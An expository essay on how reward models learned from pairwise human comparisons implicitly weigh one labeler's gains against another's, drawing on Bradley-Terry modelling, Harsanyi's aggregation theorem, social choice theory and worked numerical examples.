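# Interpersonal comparison of utility in reward models learned from comparisons

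## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what the data leave open between people

Interpersonal comparison of utility means weighing one person's gains against another person's losses on a common scale. Anyone who says that a tax does more good than harm, although it leaves some people worse off, makes such a comparison, and economists disputed for much of the twentieth century whether science could support it. The same question now comes up in training large language models. Developers train these models on rewards, which are numbers estimated from people's choices between pairs of responses. People disagree in these choices, as when one wants a blunt answer and another wants a gentle one. Their choices show which response each of them prefers, but not whether the first person's gain from a blunt answer is bigger than the second person's loss. Every method that combines their preferences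 into one model still determines how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, sometimes through a formula that its designers defend and often as a side effect of training.

### From a choice to a trained model

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the three stages that usually follow. First, the model trains on example responses that people wrote, which teaches it to follow instructions and produces the base model. Second, people called labelers look at a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these picks to assign each response a number, its reward. Third, the developers adjust the base model so that it produces high-reward responses more often. Labelers compare responses because people find that much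 easier than writing an ideal response.

Getting from a pick to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) and r(z) are the rewards of responses y and z, a labeler picks y over z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The unit of this scale is the logit. A labeler might perceive the reward of each response with a random error and pick whichever looks better at that moment. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the labeler's choice probabilities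 follow exactly this formula.

Developers fit the rewards by minimizing the logistic loss. For each recorded choice, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the response the labeler picked minus the reward of the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model puts the picked response one logit ahead, and 1.31 if it puts that response one logit behind. If a labeler compares responses y and z 100 times and picks y 75 times, the total loss is smallest at r(y) − r(z) = log(75/25), about 1.1 logits, where the predicted frequency of picking y matches the observed 75%.

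Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically hold a single comparison of any two responses, which isn't enough to estimate how often labelers prefer one to the other. The reward model estimates that frequency by generalizing from other pairs. Liu and colleagues show how this works in the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Two responses get very different rewards if labelers chose consistently on other pairs that differed in similar ways.

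The last stage uses the rewards to change the language model. For a given prompt the model gives each possible response a probability, and researchers call this whole distribution its policy. Write π_base for the base model's policy and π for the new one. Developers do not simply maximize the average reward, because the reward model is an imperfect estimate, and a policy trained hard against it drifts towards text that scores well for bad reasons. They maximize

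(average of r(y) under π) − (1/λ) × KL(π, π_base).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Consider moving a sliver of probability onto response y. The move earns r(y) and costs (1/λ) × log(π(y)/π_base(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response. If one response offered a better balance than another, moving probability towards it would improve the total, so at the optimum all the balances are equal. That makes log(π(y)/π_base(y)) equal to λr(y) plus a constant, and therefore

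π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(λ r(y)).

The number λ sets how strongly the policy tilts towards reward. (Many papers instead write the weight of the penalty, which is 1/λ.) Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula does show how a strong tilt magnifies small errors in the reward, as Halpern and colleagues warn. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.2 logits, the one with the higher reward gets 55% of their combined probability at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 20.

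Now add 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt. The choice probabilities stay the same, because the 5 cancels in the difference. The policy stays the same too, because every response picks up the same factor e^(5λ), which drops out when the probabilities must add up to 1. A shift therefore changes nothing, and the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through a toy case in which the prompt is an engine's mileage and the response is to keep the engine or replace it. He computes the policy from known rewards at λ = 2, then works backwards from the policy to the rewards:

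| Prompt | Response | Original reward | Reward read back from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards preserve the gaps within each prompt, 1.5 and 0.7, but not the levels. "Keep" scores higher at low mileage than at high mileage in the original rewards and lower in the recovered ones, yet both sets produce the same choices and the same policy.

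Tasks with several steps are an exception. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that when such tasks can end early or late, two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different best policies yet predict identical choices. An extra point per step, for instance, rewards prolonging the task. This problem does not arise for a chatbot that receives one reward for a whole response.

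Multiplying the rewards does change the trained model's behavior. If y's reward is one logit higher than z's, the base model gives them equal probability, and λ is 1, the trained model produces y 73% of the time. Tripling the rewards raises this to 95%, although the ranking of y and z is the same. With a single labeler this is harmless, because λ and the scale enter the formula only as a product, so a developer can undo the tripling by cutting λ to a third. With two labelers there are two scales but only one λ, and no choice of λ changes the ratio between the scales.

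### What choices fix about one person

How precisely a person's choices can determine their rewards, even with unlimited data, depends on the kind of choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for tasks that can have many steps. A single response to a prompt is the simplest case.

If a labeler always picks the better response, the choices determine only the order of the responses. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 predict the same choices as rewards of 1, 2 and 100. If y beats z every time, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, so the size of the learned rewards depends on how long training ran and how flexible the network is.

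Choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose a labeler prefers x to y and y to z, and can have either y for certain or a gamble that gives x with probability p and z otherwise. If the labeler is indifferent at p = 0.8, then y's utility lies eight tenths of the way from z's to x's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices between gambles meet four consistency conditions has a utility function that these choices determine up to scale and shift. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio between two differences in utility is fixed.

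Although the usual labeling task contains no gambles, Whitfill and Slocum note that a language model is itself a gamble because it produces each response with some probability, so a preference between two models is a preference between lotteries. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model a person likes best among those the method could produce. In their example, model B wins on two prompts out of three, with improvements worth 0.2 each, while model A wins on the third by removing a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100. Counting wins favors B. All these preferences belong to one person, whom they take to be the developer, so the lack of information about preference strength causes errors even when only one person's preferences are involved.

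Noisy choices carry more information about a reward than perfect ones, because their frequencies depend on the size of the differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the more the reward of y exceeds that of z, the more often the labeler picks y. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited choices of this kind determine the reward up to a shift, with no freedom of scale, but they take the size of the noise as given. If that size is s, the labeler picks y over z with probability σ((r(y) − r(z))/s). Tripling both the reward and the noise leaves this probability unchanged for every pair, so no number of choices can distinguish the two cases. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets s to 1 for everybody, which makes the logit the unit of reward for careful and careless labelers alike. If s is unknown, noisy choices determine the reward only up to scale and shift, just as choices between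 lotteries do.

Skalse and colleagues caution that even this result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise. Suppose a labeler picks y over z 73% of the time and y over w 95% of the time. Under the logistic formula, the reward difference between y and w is 3.0 times the difference between y and z. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which is no less plausible, the ratio is 2.7. Most people would consider that discrepancy tolerable.

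A more damaging objection is that choice frequencies track how easily people can tell which response is better, which is only sometimes a guide to how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Labelers would pick the improved version nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as about equally important. More data would help little when labelers agree this often. A labeler picks the worse response about once in 150 choices when the gap is 5 logits and about once in 22,000 when it is 10, so telling the two gaps apart takes a great many repetitions of the same question.

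### Two people

Person 1 would gain 2 if the model gave response A instead of response B, and person 2 would lose 1. The table also shows the effect of multiplying person 2's rewards by 3.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Person 2 × 3 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Moving from B to A raises the sum by 1 before the multiplication and lowers it by 1 afterwards. Person 2 still prefers B and would rank any set of gambles as before. If their noise is also three times larger, they err as often as before. With equal base probabilities and λ = 1, a model trained on the sum would produce A 73% of the time with the original numbers and 27% of the time with the new ones.

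The factor of 3 could mean that person 2 cares three times as much as everyone had supposed, or it could be a change of units, like giving a distance in feet instead of yards. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that the standard framework of welfare economics doesn't distinguish a real change in well-being from a change in the scale of measurement, and they propose a version that keeps track of the scales. A reward model's training data can't distinguish the two either, since person 2's choices are the same in both cases. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this problem in 1871, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) use as the epigraph to *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but "provided that the susceptibility was different in a like ratio in all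 directions" nobody could ever discover the difference.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins drew a conclusion from this that shaped economics for decades. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, held that observation can show which of two things a person prefers but not whether one person's satisfaction exceeds another's. He considered any claim about the latter a value judgment, which economists should not present as a scientific finding. Later readers often took him to mean that such comparisons are nonsense, but he did not go that far, as a writer on Mises Wire points out. Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, however, did want to ban them from welfare economics. Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reply to the economist Roy Harrod first published in 1938, called the practical implications of their disagreement very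 slender. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, went further than Robbins in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If Arrow was right, adding two labelers' rewards when training a reward model is a mistake, whereas if Robbins was right, a developer may add them but is then making a moral decision and owes the people concerned a reason for it.

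A developer also has to compare people's utilities in some way. Arrow proved that with three or more options, every method of combining people's rankings breaks at least one of a few modest conditions: it must work for all possible preferences, produce a complete and consistent ranking, respect unanimity, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and let no single person dictate the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this impossibility remains even if we know every person's utility up to scale and shift, as long as different people's scales are unrelated. Comparing utilities between people removes it.

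Different rules for combining people's rewards require different comparisons between people. A utilitarian sum requires only comparing differences, such as my gain from getting A instead of B with your loss. Adding a constant to one person's rewards doesn't change which response has the higher sum, because it raises the totals for A and B equally, but any multiplication must use the same factor for everyone. (How to weight each person is a separate question, which Harsanyi's 1955 theorem leaves open.) A rule that picks the response under which the worst-off person does best requires comparing levels, meaning whether I am better or worse off with A than you are. If we add 1 to person 1's original rewards in the table, the pairs become (3, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, so this rule picks B. If we instead add 1 to person 2's original rewards, the pairs become (2, 1) and (0, 2), so it picks A. The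 sum favors A by 1 in both cases. Taking the square root of everyone's rewards can change which response has the higher sum, but not which one the worst-off rule picks. With (3, 0) and (1, 1), that rule still picks B, while the totals go from 3 against 2 to about 1.7 against 2.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each labeler separately determines that labeler's rewards up to a shift. Shifts do not change how the summed rewards rank responses to a prompt, so a developer can compute a utilitarian sum without noticing that it depends on a comparison between people. That comparison comes from setting the scale s to 1 for both labelers. Comparing levels also requires a choice of zero for each person, such as the average reward of the base model's responses, because each labeler's shift is free on every prompt. Who a response leaves worst off can depend on that choice.

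## Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 and whether learned rewards meet its premises

A developer who adds up labelers' rewards needs a reason to do so rather than multiply them or look only at the worst-off labeler. One common reason is a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which argued that anyone who accepts three mild-looking conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The conditions concern lotteries, and a language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem seems to bear directly on the choice between policies.

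### The theorem and its proof

Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism*, state the theorem for a fixed group of people and a finite set of outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The most important of these is independence: if you prefer lottery p to lottery q, you also prefer a coin flip between p and some third lottery to a coin flip between q and that third lottery.
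2. Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms. "Society" can be anyone who ranks options on behalf of the group, such as a government or a developer.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

Write u_i(p) for person i's average utility under lottery p, and W(p) for society's. Then there are weights w_1, ..., w_n and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

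W(p) = w_1 u_1(p) + ... + w_n u_n(p) + c.

Harsanyi's own proof had a flaw, which Zoltan Domotor later repaired. D'Aspremont and Mongin present the core of the argument in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008). Each lottery gives a list of utilities, one for each person. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list have the same value for society, so the social utility W depends only on the list. If a coin flip decides between two lotteries, each person's utility for the coin flip is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries. Society's preferences also satisfy the axioms, so W averages in the same way. The only functions that average like this for every mixture are weighted sums plus a constant.

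Suppose that the lists (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) of two people's utilities are worth 0, 3 and 2 to society. The list (½, ½) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is worth 2.5. It also lies halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so (1, 1) must be worth 5, which is 3 + 2. The weights are 3 and 2. If society gave a bonus for (1, 1), for instance because nobody loses out, the two ways of calculating the worth of (½, ½) would give different values.

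Pareto indifference alone allows a weight to be zero or negative, so that society ignores a person or counts their gains as losses. *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) uses a stronger condition, under which society also prefers a lottery p to a lottery q whenever somebody prefers p and nobody prefers q. This makes every weight positive. The weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference, which requires more outcomes than people.

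### What the weights mean

In the earlier example, person 1's utilities were 2 for response A and 0 for response B, while person 2's were 0 and 1. Suppose society is indifferent between A and B. The table gives the weights that express this same judgment when we write the utilities in different units.

| Units | Person 1 (A, B) | Person 2 (A, B) | Ratio of weights, person 1 to person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
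| Original | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Person 2's utilities tripled | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 to 2 |
| Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 to 1 |

Person 2 has twice person 1's weight in the top row and two thirds of it in the middle row, but everyone's preferences and society's ranking are the same in both. Doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves every product w_i u_i unchanged, and the ranking depends only on those products. "Everyone has equal weight" is therefore incomplete until someone fixes the units. Karni and Weymark fix them by letting everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, and they openly present this choice as a value judgment.

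The theorem also doesn't pick out one ranking for society, because any set of positive weights produces a ranking that satisfies all three premises. If labeler 1 prefers A and labeler 2 prefers B, the theorem requires a developer to trade the two labelers' gains and losses at a constant rate, however well or badly off each of them is, but it doesn't determine what that rate should be.

### The objection from Sen and Weymark

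Harsanyi considered his theorem a defense of utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen disputed this in 1976, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates the objection into two parts, one about how each person's well-being is scaled and one about how different people's well-being is weighted.

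The complaint about scale is that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility describes how someone chooses between gambles, which may differ from how well their life goes. Suppose two people are each indifferent between a well-being of 4 for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0. The square root of well-being is then a utility that fits their choices, since √4 = 2 is halfway between √16 = 4 and √0 = 0. Option A gives them well-being of 16 and 0, and option B gives them 9 and 4. A utilitarian who adds up well-being picks A, where the total is 16 rather than 13. Someone who follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights on these utilities picks B, where the sum is 5 rather than 4.

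Sen argued that nobody has to measure welfare by choices between gambles. Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the axioms maximizes a sum of utilities measured this way, so calling welfare something else amounts to "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right to resist it. Before decision theory, she argues, words like "well-being" did not settle what it means for one gain to be twice as large as another, even within a single life. Harsanyi proposed one way to settle it. On her view, the 16, 9 and 4 in the example mean nothing until someone explains how to measure them, and the dispute over scale is largely about words.

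However, Greaves accepts the complaint about weights. Even if lottery utilities measure each person's well-being correctly, the theorem allows society to count one person's well-being ten times as much as another's, which no utilitarian would accept.

### Can anything fix the weights?

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. It supposes an observer who chooses between social arrangements while having an equal chance of turning out to be any member of the society. If the observer satisfies the axioms, they maximize the average of the utilities they would have in each position, so every person's weight is 1/n. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing behind such a veil of ignorance would instead protect the worst position. The bigger difficulty for reward models is that the observer must already know whether being person 1 with response A is better than being person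 2 with response B, and a developer lacks such comparisons between people.

Kaneko and Nzitat add that Harsanyi at first expected every impartial observer to arrive at the same ranking, but later treated such a ranking as only one individual's moral preferences. If his later view is right, two developers could both satisfy the theorem while weighing the same labelers differently, and the theorem could not settle their disagreement.

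The philosopher John Broome holds that a social ranking that meets the axioms already involves comparisons between people. If person 1 prefers A, person 2 prefers B, and society ranks A higher, society has judged person 1's gain to be more important than person 2's loss. A result of d'Aspremont and Mongin supports him. They prove that a ranking of lists of utilities satisfies independence exactly when it is unaffected by shifting each person's utilities by a separate amount and rescaling everyone's by a common factor, as a ranking by utilitarian sum is. They obtain equal weights by adding a condition called anonymity, under which swapping two people's utilities makes no difference to society. But swapping my 3 for your 1 merely relabels us only if your unit is as large as mine, so anonymity cannot establish common units because it already assumes them.

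Jacob Nebel, in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), disagrees with Broome about what the theorem presupposes. He treats each weight as a quantity with units, like an exchange rate in dollars per euro. Tripling a person's utilities is then a change of units, and the weight changes to match. On this reading, a weighted sum makes sense even if there are no facts about whether one person's well-being exceeds another's. Broome and Nebel both explain what the weights mean once somebody has a social ranking, which is little help to a developer who is still deciding how to rank the responses.

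Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that the weights can be separated from the utilities if society gives up expected utility. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond pointed out a separate reason to consider giving it up. Suppose A gives person 1 a utility of 1 and person 2 a utility of 0, and B does the reverse. If society is indifferent between A and B, the independence axiom implies that it is also indifferent between A and a coin flip between A and B. Many people think the coin flip is fairer because it gives each person a chance.

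One rule that agrees with Diamond values a lottery at half the utility of the worse-off person plus half the average utility. It gives A and B a value of 0.25 each, and the coin flip 0.5. Under this rule, one extra unit of utility for person 1 adds ¾ to the value when person 1 is worse off and ¼ when person 2 is. Person 1's gains therefore count three times as much as person 2's in the first case and a third as much in the second, and the switch comes where the two are equally well off. Anyone who knew society's whole ranking could locate this switch, and tripling person 2's utilities would put it in the wrong place. So the ranking fixes the two people's utilities relative to each other, in both level and unit.

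Mononen proves this for a family of rules that value a lottery at the lowest of several weighted sums. The weights can be separated from the utilities whenever every possible transfer from one person to another changes the total in at least one situation. A plain weighted sum fails this condition because some transfer leaves it unchanged in every situation, and Mononen calls it a knife-edge case. The result identifies how a given society compares people, but not whether it compares them correctly. It also requires a complete social ranking, which the developer has to design when training a language model.

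### Labelers choose between texts, and the theorem is about gambles

Some papers on language models cite the theorem. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a new way to fit one reward model to people who disagree, and they cite Harsanyi to justify their target, the average of everyone's utilities. They concede in a footnote that their utilities are over definite outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns utilities over lotteries, but the gap is wider than the footnote suggests.

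Suppose a labeler picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry rewards are then 2, 1 and 0. If these were also the labeler's lottery utilities, the labeler would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. But the labeler may well refuse the coin flip. Perhaps A is an excellent answer, B is a plain correct one, and C leaves out a warning, so the labeler would gamble only if the chance of A were at least 80%. The lottery utilities, on the same 0-to-2 scale, would then be 2, 1.6 and 0. The labeling data are equally consistent with either set of lottery utilities, because the labeler compares only definite texts, not lotteries.

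The choice of measure can change which response has the higher total. Suppose the first labeler prefers A to B by 1 in Bradley-Terry reward but by only 0.4 in lottery utility, and a second labeler prefers B to A by 0.7 on both measures. If a developer adds the Bradley-Terry rewards, A comes out ahead by 0.3, but if they add the lottery utilities, B comes out ahead by 0.3.

The theorem justifies adding lottery utilities only. The gamble is also realistic, since a model that produces A half the time and C the other half exposes this labeler to the same bet they would refuse. A developer could test the assumption directly by asking labelers to choose between a definite response and a stated mixture of two others. Some labelers might still have no lottery utilities, since the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that common choices between gambles violate independence.

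### The training objective as society's ranking

The obvious candidate for society's ranking in training is the objective that the developer maximizes, which is the average reward minus (1/λ) times the KL divergence from the base model. Average reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses, as the axioms require, but the divergence is not.

Suppose the summed rewards of A and B are equal, the base model produces each half the time, and λ = 1. A policy that always produces A and a policy that always produces B each incur a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so the objective ranks them equally. A policy that mixes them half and half incurs no penalty and scores higher than either, which violates independence. The objective favors mixing because of the penalty, not because mixing is fairer, as in Diamond's coin-flip example. If the base model produces A 90% of the time, the best policy also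 produces A 90% of the time, regardless of what the two labelers would think of those odds.

With this lopsided base model, the objective can even contradict a preference that all labelers share. The penalty is 0.11 for always producing A and 2.30 for always producing B. If every labeler prefers B by 2 logits and the developer averages their rewards, the objective still ranks "always A" above "always B".

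A developer can reasonably answer that the penalty is a precaution against errors in the reward model, not part of anyone's view of what is good. Society's ranking is then the average reward alone, which does satisfy the axioms, and the trained policy only approximates what society ranks highest. Training still moves the policy in the right direction. In the lopsided example, the optimal policy produces B 45% of the time, up from 10%.

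The nonlinear objective does not provide Mononen's benefit of separating weights from utilities, because it is nonlinear in the probabilities of responses and not in how it combines people. Each person enters only through the product of their weight and their reward, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the objective unchanged.

### When everyone prefers a response and the reward model does not

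Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model that computes a response's reward as a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. In one instance of their construction, the responses a, b and c have near-copies a′, b′ and c′, and each of the six responses has two features. Sixty percent of labelers share one ranking and forty percent share another, and the reward model sees every labeler's choice on every pair.

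| Response | Features | Rank for 60% of labelers | Rank for 40% of labelers | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| b | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
| c | 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Every labeler ranks c′ above c, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts c slightly higher because it has only two feature weights, about 0.22 and 0.09, to account for all fifteen pairs. For c′ to beat c, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. The other pairs push the weights away from this ratio, especially the twelve that compare across the three families of near-copies. The features of c and c′ are so similar that ranking them correctly does little to reduce the loss. The error is only about 0.02 logits, but at λ = 20 a model that starts with c and c′ equally likely ends up giving c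 59% of their combined probability.

The features can represent each group's preferences. Feature weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the majority's ranking, and weights of −1 and 0 reproduce the minority's. Both sets of weights put c′ above c, so any positive combination of them does too. The fitted reward is therefore not a positively weighted sum of rewards that match the labelers' own rankings. Fitting a reward to each group separately and adding the two would have respected the unanimous preference.

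Ge and colleagues prove the failure for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss. The failure depends on restricting the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that if every response can have its own free reward, the Bradley-Terry fit always ranks a unanimously preferred response higher. They also report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure from linear rewards to richer classes. Real reward models share parameters across all responses, which allows them to generalize, so the problem can't be dismissed as an artifact of linearity. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, so they don't establish how often the failure occurs in practice.

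Their repair starts from majority votes. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses that a majority ranks below it. The method considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Within those limits, it puts the response with the highest possible score first, then fills second place the same way, and so on. This guarantees unanimity, but a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 99%, so the method does not use the weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem was supposed to justify. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm for learning a linear reward that violates unanimity less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model, on synthetic and real preference data.

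If a reward model has 4,000 fixed features and 10,000 people supply the labels, at most 4,000 of their rewards can be linearly independent, so the condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique fails. Even with everyone's units settled, many different sets of weights would yield the same summed reward, so nobody could work out from the sum how much each labeler counted.

### What is left of the case for averaging

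Part of Harsanyi's argument still holds. A developer who thinks that policies should be ranked in line with expected utility, and that unanimous preferences should prevail, has good reason to add up labelers' lottery utilities and to reject rules such as maximizing the worst-off labeler's reward. Someone persuaded by Diamond's coin flip can reject the first premise and keep the second, and both positions are coherent.

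To reach an average of learned rewards, the developer must also assume that the rewards match the labelers' lottery utilities and that the training method produces a sum of them. Aouad and colleagues address the second assumption with an estimator they designed because the standard fit does not recover the average. Their equal weights come from a condition they list among the theorem's premises, that society treats users symmetrically.

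Like anonymity, that condition is meaningful only if the users' utilities are in common units. Their model gets these units from the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that everyone's choice noise is the same size. Harsanyi's theorem is equally consistent with any other choice of units.

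## Two labelers with different error rates: choice noise as the unit of reward

Adding Bradley-Terry rewards with equal weights makes sense only if a logit represents the same amount of reward for every labeler, and that amount depends on how noisy the labeler's choices are. Suppose that r_i(y) measures labeler i's reward on a scale that we can compare between people, and that s_i is the size of that labeler's choice noise. Choices reveal rewards only relative to noise, and the Bradley-Terry model sets everyone's noise to 1, so the reward it estimates is r_i/s_i, plus a shift. A developer who adds these estimates with equal weights therefore gives the original rewards interpersonal weights of 1/s_i, so a labeler who is twice as noisy counts half as much.

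*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which simulates labelers with varying noise, points out that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. A labeler who picks the better of two options 90% of the time would pick it 75% of the time if their noise doubled.

Papers on reward learning usually set the noise scale to 1 without comment. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, include a noise scale in their model of labelers, then set it to 1 for simplicity. This is harmless because a developer can compensate by changing λ. Their earlier assumption that all labelers have the same noise scale is stronger.

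### Noticeable differences as a common currency

Psychologists measured preferences in units of noise long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, and that the spread of these impressions can serve as the unit of a scale. He used the method to measure things that have no physical scale, such as how serious people consider various crimes. Each student in his study judged each pair of crimes once, so how often one crime was judged more serious than another reflected disagreement between students, not variation in one student's judgments.

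The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. This implies that each option has a positive number and that people choose in proportion to these numbers, whose logarithms are Bradley-Terry rewards. In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula by assuming that people always pick the option with the highest utility. His Gumbel-distributed term represents influences on the choice that the researcher doesn't observe, so it need not be a mistake. For example, a commuter who takes the bus on Tuesdays may have a good reason that isn't in the data. Such models estimate utility divided by the size of the noise. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that two groups of consumers can therefore seem to have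 different tastes when only their noise differs.

Thurstone, Luce and McFadden were explaining choices, not weighing one person's welfare against another's. The economist Francis Edgeworth had proposed a way to do that in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He measured pleasure in just perceivable increments, the smallest changes a person can notice, and counted every increment as equal, whoever feels it. He conceded that he could not prove this, and compared it to the rule in probability that treats cases as equally likely when nothing tells them apart. Psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of log 3, or about 1.1 logits. Adding logits across labelers is Edgeworth's proposal with a slightly smaller unit.

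Later economists tried to derive the principle from something more basic. Yew-Kwang Ng started in 1975 from a condition about majorities: if at least half the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, society should prefer x. Suppose a change gives one person slightly more than one noticeable step and takes slightly less than one from another. The loser doesn't notice, so society should prefer the change, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The only exchange rate consistent with both results is one step for one step. In 2019 Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa assumed that when a change affects only one person, society notices it exactly when that person does. Each person's just-noticeable difference then has to match society's, which again gives the steps equal weight.

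Amartya Sen gave the best-known objection in 1970, against a proposal by Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz to count how many levels of preference each person can tell apart. Suppose one person finds everything either magnificent or horrible, while another distinguishes excellent, good, mediocre, poor and awful. If we count levels, the first person's move from horrible to magnificent matters no more than the second person's move from poor to mediocre. Edgeworth accepted that his principle favors more sensitive people. He thought people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more, and he used this to defend privileges of birth and sex.

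The rule gives more weight to labelers who make finer distinctions. If an editor can distinguish ten grades of clarity and a reader only three, the editor has nine steps between the least clear response and the clearest, and the reader has two. The editor's preference for the clearest response then counts four and a half times as much as the reader's, even though the reader may be the one who has to use the response.

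Ng's argument doesn't help here because it relies on a threshold below which people notice no difference, and the Bradley-Terry model has no such threshold. A labeler with a preference of half a logit picks the preferred response 62% of the time, so even a small loss counts for someone who prefers the alternative.

### A labeler who stops paying attention

Labeler 1 picks response A over response B 85% of the time, and labeler 2 picks B 80% of the time. If labeler 1 becomes distracted and answers a fifth of the comparisons at random, they pick A only 78% of the time (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50%).

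| | Labeler 1's reward for A over B | Labeler 2's reward for B over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 attentive | 1.73 (picks A 85%) | 1.39 (picks B 80%) | A ahead by 0.35 |
| Labeler 1 distracted | 1.27 (picks A 78%) | 1.39 (picks B 80%) | B ahead by 0.12 |

The sum now favors B, although labeler 1 still likes A as much as before. If the base model gives the two responses equal probability and λ is 20, the share of A falls from 99.9% to 8%. The sum switches from A to B when labeler 1 answers one pair in seven at random.

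If labeler 1 guesses on a fifth of the pairs, they can't pick a response more than 90% of the time, so no fitted reward difference can exceed 2.2 logits. The difference for a response they would otherwise pick 99% of the time drops from 4.6 logits to 2.1, while the difference for one they would pick 60% of the time only drops from 0.41 to 0.32. Labeler 1 therefore loses the most influence where they care the most, and multiplying all their rewards by one number can't restore it.

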